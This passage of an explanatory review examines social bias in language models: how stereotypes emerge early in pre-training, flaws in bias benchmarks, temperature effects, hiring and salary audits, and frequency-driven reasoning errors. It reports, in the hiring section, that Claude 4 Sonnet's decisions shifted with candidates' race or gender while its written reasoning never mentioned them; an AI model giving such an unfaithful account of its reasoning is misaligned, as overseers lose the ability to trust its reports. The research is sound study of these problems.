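Both repairs were designed for fixed word embeddings. A modern language model computes embeddings as it processes text and never builds a table of PMI values, so it might have acquired its stereotypes some other way. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to find when stereotypes appear.

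The study measured bias with two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean that the model has no overall preference for either kind of sentence.

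The most complete record is for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. In the table, "mid-training" means a short extra stage between pre-training and post-training. It used 51 billion tokens, after 4 trillion in pre-training.

| Point in training | CrowS-Pairs score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1 |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9 |
| Step 130,000 (6.8% of pre-training) | 58.1 |
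| End of pre-training | 59.7 |
| End of mid-training | 59.8 |
| After training on instructions | 59.1 |
| Final chat version | 59.7 |

According to Yahia and colleagues, the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 training steps, with nearly two thirds of the total rise in the first 10,000. The larger OLMo models and Pythia 1B, an older open model, showed the same pattern. Step 130,000 is early in training, but by then the model had processed about 270 billion tokens, roughly 4,500 times as many as a child has encountered by the age of five.

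The researchers computed PMI in samples of each model's training text to connect the scores with co-occurrence. For example, one StereoSet pair describes Italy as full of either *lazy* or *diligent* people. For that pair, they subtracted the PMI of *Italy* and *diligent* from the PMI of *Italy* and *lazy*, counting words up to 40 places apart. They then checked whether the model leaned more towards the stereotype in pairs with a larger difference. Because common words and short sentences can distort both measures, they adjusted for word frequency and sentence length.

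There was no relation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, it was reliably positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both sets of sentences, and it stayed fairly stable through the later stages. It also held for most types of bias when each was considered separately. OLMo 2 1B was still a poor language model at step 2,000. When predicting the last word of a story passage, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 700 equally likely words, compared with about five at the end of pre-training.

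This timing fits Yahia and colleagues' explanation that stereotypes are frequent patterns of co-occurrence, which a model learns by the same process as the rest of the language. The evidence is a correlation, though, which may be weak even if it is reliably above zero. Words that co-occur also tend to share neighbours, so the analysis cannot show whether the model learned the association from the two words appearing together or from their shared neighbours.

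The researchers also tested whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype, using small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They first added random noise to the embedding of the group word, such as *Italy*, which weakened the model's leaning towards the stereotype. They then restored the original internal state at one place in the network at a time and measured how much of the leaning returned. In the pre-trained models, restoring the group word's state in the first layer brought back 58% to 82% of what the noise had removed.

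Next they transplanted states between the pre-trained and post-trained versions of the same model. At the same place in the network, a transplanted state performed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own. The strength of the leanings changed a little. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, which other researchers have also identified as the main source of cognitive biases. Their results support only the narrower claim that ordinary post-training, which mostly has other aims, leaves these sentence probabilities where they were. That is less surprising given how little post-training changed the weights. The typical similarity (1 means identical direction) between a weight matrix before and after was 0.987 in Llama 3.2 and above 0.99 in the other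 two models. The study did not test post-training designed to reduce bias, and a model can give users different answers while its probabilities for these sentences stay the same. All the models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion weights.

### What sentence pairs measure

Much of this evidence depends on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and both have weaknesses that the study's own numbers expose. The clearest is that 50% is not a neutral starting point. These are the CrowS-Pairs scores of OLMo 2 1B before and after pre-training, for several categories:

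| Category | Pairs | Untrained (%) | End of pre-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 320 | 56.9 | 64.7 |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7 | 43.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Disability | 65 | 52.3 | 75.4 |

An untrained network has not learned any associations with religion. It gives every token nearly the same probability, so its score probably depends on how many tokens each sentence takes up for its length. In four out of five religion pairs, this happens to favour the sentence without the stereotype. After pre-training, the score is 43.2%, which would usually be read as a bias against religious stereotypes. But training moved the score 22 points towards the stereotypes, almost three times as far as for gender, where the final score looks much worse.

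The average hides such differences. Ten versions of Pythia with 410 million weights had a mean CrowS-Pairs score of 51.3%, which looks close to unbiased, but that mean includes 72% for disability and 38% for religion. On StereoSet, the same models averaged 58.3%. A developer who relied on only one of these collections might adopt a change that reduces measured bias on it but increases measured bias on the other.

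Counting pairs also discards the size of each preference. A model scores 100% whether it always gives the stereotyped sentence 1% more probability or a thousand times more. The pairs also do not distinguish false beliefs from accurate statistics that nobody should apply to an individual. One StereoSet example contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one. A model could assign a higher probability to the first because of a prejudice, because of who plays chess in the countries that produce most text, or because "Asian" is the more common adjective.

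Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) add in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* that researchers wrote many such tests by hand or from templates, so the sentences vary little and often sound unnatural. Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems but are too hard for models early in training. When Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test, the smaller models kept choosing particular answer letters regardless of the question. This can give a model a bias score near zero simply because it is bad at the test.

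The finding that bias appears early still holds, because the early rise shows up on both collections and the flaws are the same at every checkpoint. But because of these flaws, the final scores should not be used to measure how biased a model is.

### Luck and the choice of data

Two models trained on the same text can still differ, because training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Overall scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for physical appearance varied more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

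The category has only 72 pairs, so the 19-point spread amounts to 14 pairs. If each model had decided every pair by tossing a coin weighted 57 to 43, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, close to the actual 5.9. The result therefore supports using longer tests more than it supports the view that luck determines how a model treats people's looks. The researchers advise against picking a favourable seed, because the seeds that came closest to 50% on one collection were different from those on the other.

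They also compared 25 models that differed only in how their data sources were chosen, filtered and mixed. Each model had a billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%. Within CrowS-Pairs, scores varied by 15 points for physical appearance and 24 for age, both small categories.

Few of the changes had a consistent effect. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both collections, but moved the scores for race in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Mixing two corpora produced a StereoSet score between those of the two corpora alone when a quarter or a half of the text came from the higher-scoring corpus, but a score higher than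 both when three quarters did.

In one recipe, the developers kept only the 3% of a corpus that a filter for educational text ranked highest. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, much more than it varied between seeds, but the StereoSet score fell by only two points. The filter came from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus in which Deas and colleagues found almost no African American English. It may therefore have lowered the scores by removing text by and about some of the groups concerned, and the study does not separate this effect from a reduction in prejudice.

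### Experiments that change the text on purpose

Changing a data recipe alters many things at once, so a cleaner test changes only the sentences expected to matter. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, a study of the tendency to favour one's own group. They had 56 language models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Across all the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human sentences from four training corpora, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%.

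The researchers then trained several of the models further on tweets by supporters of the two main American parties. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are". Afterward they were 361% higher. The odds of a negative sentence had been 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are", and this difference rose to 550%.

Finally, the researchers tested the suspected cause by training the smallest version of GPT-2 on the tweets seven times, removing none, half or all of the positive sentences about the writer's own group, the negative sentences about other groups, or both. When they removed both kinds completely, the bias returned to about the level of the original model or below it. Removing only half of them had little effect.

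This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and the bias changed with it. Cleaning worked only when it was nearly complete, which bears on Beuls and Van Eecke's doubts about it. Cleaning was also easy in this case, because a program can recognise a hostile sentence about "them". The experiment added training to a finished model, which may be easier to influence than one that is learning a language from trillions of tokens. Researchers working with Pythia came closer to that situation by studying how the frequency of gendered terms in pre-training text affects gender bias.

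In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model from scratch on only 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters. They used a second network to separate the model's internal activity into features, then checked which features responded to 665 prompts about eleven themes, such as marriage, class and duty. Features for gender and kinship were the most prominent, as expected if a corpus shapes what a model represents. But this is weak evidence, since the researchers chose the themes in advance and had no model trained on other books for comparison. The result also doesn't show that the model is biased, since any reader must represent gender to understand these novels.

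### Skew without gendered words

If models learned gender bias only from direct co-occurrence, they should be neutral about sentences in which no word leans towards either gender. To test this, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues scored each word by subtracting its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with *he* from its PMI with *she*, using counts from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. They had ChatGPT write sentences around words with scores near zero, made a male and a female version of each, and discarded any sentence containing a word with a score far from zero. One of the remaining sentences was "We appreciate that she's here", paired with "We appreciate that he's here".

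A model counted as neutral about a pair if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models tested were neutral about only 9% to 41% of the sentences. For the example above, 22 of them preferred *he*. Excluding sentences with gendered words hardly affected the results on the new sentences, and neither using larger models nor removing duplicate texts from the training data made a consistent difference.

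Belem and colleagues infer that bias does not come solely from gendered words, but they do not determine its source. PMI may be part of the explanation, because it removes the general imbalance between *he* and *she*, which a model that predicts text has to reproduce. In the invented corpus at the start of this section, *he* is twice as common as *she*. A word with the same PMI for both would therefore occur near *he* twice as often as near *she*. A model that matched the text perfectly would make *he* twice as probable, so the test would count it as biased.

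This could help to explain why every model favoured men in two older sets of sentences about occupations, even after the researchers had removed the sentences with gendered words. It cannot explain the results for the new sentences, where the direction of the bias varied between models. Among the shortest new sentences, the share of pairs that leaned female was 48 percentage points higher than the share that leaned male in OLMo 7B, but 52 points lower in Mixtral.

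Small leanings may also add up. The researchers judged each sentence by its single most gendered word, so a sentence with five words that each lean slightly towards *he* would pass the filter, although together they may favour *he* strongly. Indirect links could contribute too, since a word that seldom occurs near either pronoun can still acquire a leaning from its neighbours, as *caregiver* did in the compressed table. Some of the skew may be due to chance. Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, were neutral on between 12% and 31% of the shortest sentences, with no trend by size.

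Belem and colleagues looked for hidden patterns in the sentences and found no obvious ones, so these explanations remain untested. Whichever is right, deleting every sentence in which an occupation appears near *he* or *she* would not guarantee a neutral model.

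## How associations turn into biased answers and decisions

An association inside a model affects users only when it changes an output. How often that happens depends on how the program chooses words and how much the input leaves unspecified.

### From probabilities to words

Pre-training pushes a model to copy the frequencies in its text. The quantity it minimises, cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in an invented corpus "The nurse said that" continues with *she* 80% of the time and with *he* 20%. If the model gives *she* the probability q and *he* the rest, its average loss is

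loss(q) = −0.8 × log₂ q − 0.2 × log₂(1 − q)

The loss is 1 bit at q = 0.5, 0.72 bits at q = 0.8 and 1.34 bits at q = 0.99. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.8, so training penalises both a model that treats men and women equally and one that exaggerates the stereotype.

The choice of words can then add the exaggeration that training avoided. A program can draw each word at random according to the model's probabilities, but developers often lower a setting called the temperature, T, to make the output less erratic. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *she* becomes

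0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

At temperature zero the program always takes the likeliest word.

| Model's probability for *she* | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 52% | 100% |

If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a nurse being a woman and 0.2 to the nurse being a man, the nurse would be a man in about 200 of a thousand stories sampled at temperature 1, about 59 at temperature 0.5, and none at temperature 0.

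An audit at temperature zero can also miss a bias, because it detects bias only in borderline cases. If a man's name lowers the probability of "yes, interview" from 0.70 to 0.60, the answer is still yes, but a smaller drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer to no, and the man loses the interview.

### When the input leaves the answer open

Evidence can override an association. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

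odds after the evidence = odds before it × strength of the evidence

Suppose a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and someone asks which of them was the secretary. An association between women and secretarial work might put the odds at 4 to 1 for the woman. If the text contains no evidence about their roles, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the text also mentions that the man took the notes, which is perhaps 1,000 times as likely if he was the secretary as if she was, multiplying by that ratio makes the odds 250 to 1 for the man. A language model does not explicitly multiply odds, but one that predicts text well has to behave roughly as if it did.

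Parrish and colleagues introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering in *BBQ* (2021), and *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) explains it with the example of the late secretary. The benchmark has 58,492 items, built from handwritten templates that each target a documented stereotype. The ambiguous version of an item lacks the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". The informative version adds a sentence that supplies this information, and the right answer often contradicts the stereotype. Without the informative versions, a model that answered "unknown" to everything would look unbiased.

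Each template also has two questions, only one of which portrays the person negatively. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the test, explains that a model with a stereotype picks the stereotyped group for the negative question and the other group for the second. A model that picks the same group both times may just prefer the word for that group.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

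GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. It also rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and seven other chat models less directly, using 33,600 prompts that covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

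The first test adapts the Implicit Association Test. The model receives a shuffled list of words and labels each with one of two names, such as Julia or Ben. The score is the share of wedding words labelled *Julia* plus the share of office words labelled *Ben*, minus 1. If the model labels three of seven wedding words *Julia* and six of seven office words *Ben*, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means a complete split along the stereotype.

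In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then divides two tasks between them. In one example, Julia and Ben were a married couple running a workshop on weddings and another on management, and GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for a secretary job and White candidates for an executive job.

On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. Larger models had stronger word associations, but their decisions were no more biased than those of smaller models. GPT-4's word-association results were the same whether its output was deterministic or random, so low temperature does not explain them.

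The forced choice probably explains part of the gap between these results and those from BBQ. Neither test offers "unknown" as an answer, so a slight leaning can determine the answer, as it does when a program always picks the most likely word. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, the bias shrank. Some of the words are also ambiguous. In one run GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with *white* and all eight unpleasant ones with *black*, but *white* and *black* have many uses unrelated to people. The bias was weaker for African names and absent for Asian and Hispanic ones.

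Bai and colleagues also found that a one-point rise in the word-association score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a biased decision. To measure this, they had GPT-4 complete both tests in a single prompt, so its word list was part of the text it was continuing when it made the decision. This could have made the word list and the decision agree more than they would have in separate prompts.

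### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test with and without such reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, and ran each test 50 times per model and condition.

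| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models fell by more than two thirds, while the small changes in the other two could be due to chance. The drop for Anthropic's Claude is more convincing than the one for OpenAI, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, whereas they had to compare two different OpenAI models.

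A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens word associations in general. *Cause* is a neutral word, but it often occurs near words like *damage* and *illness*, while *restore* occurs near *health* and *peace*. Without reasoning, the models tended to match words like *cause* with unpleasant words and words like *restore* with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any of the models.

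Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from post-training, which cover stereotypes but not the word *cause*. This would explain why reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, and almost none on words for skin tone such as *dark* and *light*, which have many other uses. If they are right, the association stays in the model, and reasoning only makes the model less likely to act on it. The lower scores could also mean that the models recognise this kind of test.

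Reasoning has reduced bias less reliably in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models that screened résumés under instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setting, these instructions brought the bias close to zero. When the prompt also described Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, gaps reached 12% and favoured Black and female candidates.

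Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activity. They found the directions that distinguish candidates by race and by gender, then moved each candidate's representation to the midpoint. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, even when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. Gonen and Goldberg had found that word embeddings still contain plenty of gender information after a similar repair. The two results are compatible, because Karvonen and Marks measured decisions and did not test whether a candidate's gender could still be recovered from the model.

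### Audits with matched résumés

Economists study hiring discrimination by sending employers applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of identity. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 of them to large American companies, which contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. Choosing between two otherwise identical résumés is like answering an ambiguous BBQ question, except that the model usually has no "unknown" option.

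Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models fictitious applications for about 6,000 real job advertisements. They had each model answer yes or no, at temperature zero, for 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. They also compared male and female names for 13 of the models. In the table, a positive number means that the model favoured White or male candidates.

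| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no reliable gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not reliable) |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (not reliable) | +0.11 (not reliable) |

No model released since 2024 reliably favoured White or male candidates. Most favoured Black or female ones, and the largest racial gap was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model. Even GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to both candidates in 94% of the pairs that compared a White and a Black candidate. Its racial gap comes entirely from the other pairs, where only the White candidate succeeded in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443.

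Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models they studied dates from before 2024, and its behaviour depends on the task. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a study with about 361,000 fictitious résumés found that five models, including GPT-3.5, favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

An early version of that study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), shows how an average can hide such a pattern. A GPT model scored Black men 0.303 points lower than White men and Black women 0.379 points higher, but the average gap between Black and White candidates was only 0.074 points.

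Most of the recent audits of hiring decisions find that language models prefer women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado that found this preference in nearly all of the 22 models it tested, across 70 professions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases in six models on three tasks, all in favour of women. But its hiring task covered only software engineering, where a preference for women runs against the stereotype, so it cannot show whether the models would also prefer women for jobs stereotyped as female, such as nursing.

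### Better chances, lower pay

The direction of gender bias can differ between hiring and pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most proposed lower pay for women. The average pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

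The versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager", because people often describe men and women in such terms. To separate the effect of the names from that of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions between men and women on 300 résumés and tested four of the models again.

When the description stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.19% to 1.47% in three models and had no reliable effect in GPT-4o mini. In the senior role, they had a reliable effect in only one model. The male-style description raised the estimate by 1.03% to 2.85% in all eight cases.

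Some of this may be defensible, since an employer could have reasons to pay a technical lead more. But deleting names from résumés would not close the gap as long as people describe equally qualified men and women differently. Similarly, models suggest less prestigious jobs to people who write in African American English, even when nobody has mentioned race.

A model can therefore favour women in one decision and men in another, so a single bias score is a poor guide to how it will treat either group. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when a question looks like a test of fairness. A salary estimate may look less like such a test, but neither study tested this.

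### What the reversals mean for the idea that models copy text

If models simply copied the prejudices of employers, they would reject Black applicants more often than White ones. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared 29 models with earlier experiments on human employers. This table shows how often employers and the 20 models with post-training chose members of three groups, compared with equally qualified people outside the group:

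| Group | Human employers | Models after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +4% | +13% |
| Black candidates | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled candidates | −41% | −6% |

Several research teams, including Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had suspected that post-training causes the reversals. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten models before and after post-training. The advantage for women grew from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to 8%.

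However, the versions without post-training were hardly fair either, since qualifications had almost no effect on their decisions. Post-training made education and experience count three to five times as much, so some of the growth in bias may come from the models starting to respond to the candidates at all. This cannot fully explain the results for gender and race, whose influence grew about fivefold, more than that of any qualification. The influence of disability grew by a factor of 2.5, less than that of any qualification.

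Post-training also worsened age bias. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between two applicants in 76 occupations, again before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the shift occurred when the models learned from example answers. That stage also improved their ability to choose well-qualified applicants more than any other.

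Post-training also made the models more alike. The share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The later share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can apply to another, but this helps less if the next employer's software makes the same decision.

These results show that a model's decisions can differ from the behaviour of the people whose text it learned from. Wang and colleagues found weak preferences for Black and female candidates before post-training, so the results do not show that post-training created the preference. The earlier preferences may also come from text. People who write about discrimination often do so to condemn it, and text is not a record of hiring decisions, so a model could copy its text faithfully without copying employers' decisions. Nobody has tested this explanation.

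The older associations can persist despite these reversals. For example, a model can still associate nurses with women even if it prefers the female candidate for an engineering job. Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training hardly changed which stereotyped sentences a model assigned high probability to. Similarly, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that post-training generally raised the level of expertise in models' responses but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

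Beuls and Van Eecke's account, that training reproduces patterns in the corpus, explains these associations better than it explains the hiring decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can even develop biases while performing tasks. Better pre-training text, or a different way of learning language, would not by itself prevent biases that arise later.

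## Biases towards frequent and familiar wording

A model that learns from text is biased towards common text, even in tasks where frequency should not matter, such as counting letters or checking an argument. Stereotypes are one case of this bias. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists social biases among the effects of training on next-word prediction, along with errors on rare tasks and unlikely answers.

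### A prior multiplied by evidence

McCoy and colleagues explain this preference with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the best output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the evidence, or how well the output fits the input. The second is the prior, or how probable the output is regardless of the input. In Resnik's formula, reliance on the prior counts as bias. If a task has only one correct answer, the evidence should rule out all the others. But a neural network's estimate of the evidence is rarely that exact, so several answers remain possible and the prior helps to choose between them.

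For example, GPT-4 counted a list of 30 letters correctly, but also answered 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text. Suppose it is five times as common, and that the model's rough count favours the true number by 3 to 1. (Both figures are invented.)

| Letters in the list | Evidence from the count | Prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 to 1 for 30 | 5 to 1 for 30 | 15 to 1 for 30 (right) |
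| 29 | 3 to 1 for 29 | 5 to 1 for 30 | 5 to 3 for 30 (wrong) |
| 29, counted carefully | 100 to 1 for 29 | 5 to 1 for 30 | 20 to 1 for 29 (right) |

The count is equally good in the first two rows, and only the prior makes one answer right and the other wrong. The association between women and secretarial work would outweigh a weak clue in the same way. The last row shows that better evidence can outweigh a prior without changing it, so a model that makes no errors on a test may still have the preference.

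### Ciphers and unlikely sentences

Rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The same steps decode any message, so its content should not matter. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of 100 sentences. The first set contained likely sentences from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). For the second, they replaced some words with improbable ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). For the third, they shuffled the words of the sentences in the second set.

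GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences but only 13% of the least likely ones. It correctly reversed the order of the words in a sequence 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

The frequency of the task also affects accuracy. People use rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, to hide puzzle hints online, and it is over 100 times as common in web text as the same cipher with a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, but it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12.

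Training models to reason before they answer has reduced these effects but not eliminated them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

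The model had less trouble with the rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. It also sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, the model did substantially better at alphabetical order.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no errors in either condition. The test shows that models now count letters well, but it did not compare common answers with uncommon ones, so it does not show whether the preference for common ones has gone.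 The sorting result suggests that harder tasks could reveal it again.

### Accepting a conclusion from memory

Frequent text can also distort a model's judgement of whether one statement follows from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed from it. They found an attestation bias, a tendency to accept a conclusion because the training text probably contains it.

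Researchers replaced the premises of inferences with random ones about the same people or things, then tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B still accepted the conclusions. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. When the researchers checked the new premises by hand, about 10% still supported the conclusion by accident. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion if they had called it true when asked about it separately.

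The second bias depends on word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and many valid inferences go from the specific to the general, such as from "she sprints" to "she runs". A model can therefore often guess correctly by checking whether the premise has rarer wording than the conclusion. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise had the rarer wording.

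LLaMA and PaLM had no post-training, so both biases probably come from pre-training. But the evidence for the first bias shows little about the effect of wording itself. McKenna and colleagues did not search the training text. Instead, they took the model's judgment that a conclusion was true as a sign that the text contained it. This measures what a model treats as true, regardless of the sentences it learned from. The second bias is more clearly an effect of wording, because the researchers measured it with word frequencies from books.

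*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes several ways to reduce attestation bias. One is to replace names with labels for their type, such as "location X", so the model has no particular fact to recall.

Like models with attestation bias, more recent models give too little weight to the evidence in front of them, in this case when it contradicts an earlier conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias of this kind in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though Qwen3-32B with extended thinking had almost none on one of the two types. The study did not retest attestation bias.

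### Believable but invalid arguments

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives an invalid example: all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. People often accept this argument, but they are much less likely to accept one with the same form in which some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors.

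In a classic experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. The language models they tested, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, also tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not the arguments were valid. Problems that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too, even among problems matched for validity and believability.

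Familiar content can also help. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". People do better when the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule concerns the drinking age. Several models also did better with realistic rules, and the large ones generally outperformed the human participants.

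Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Accuracy when logic and belief agree (%) | Accuracy when they conflict (%) | Gap (points) |
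|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1 | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 |

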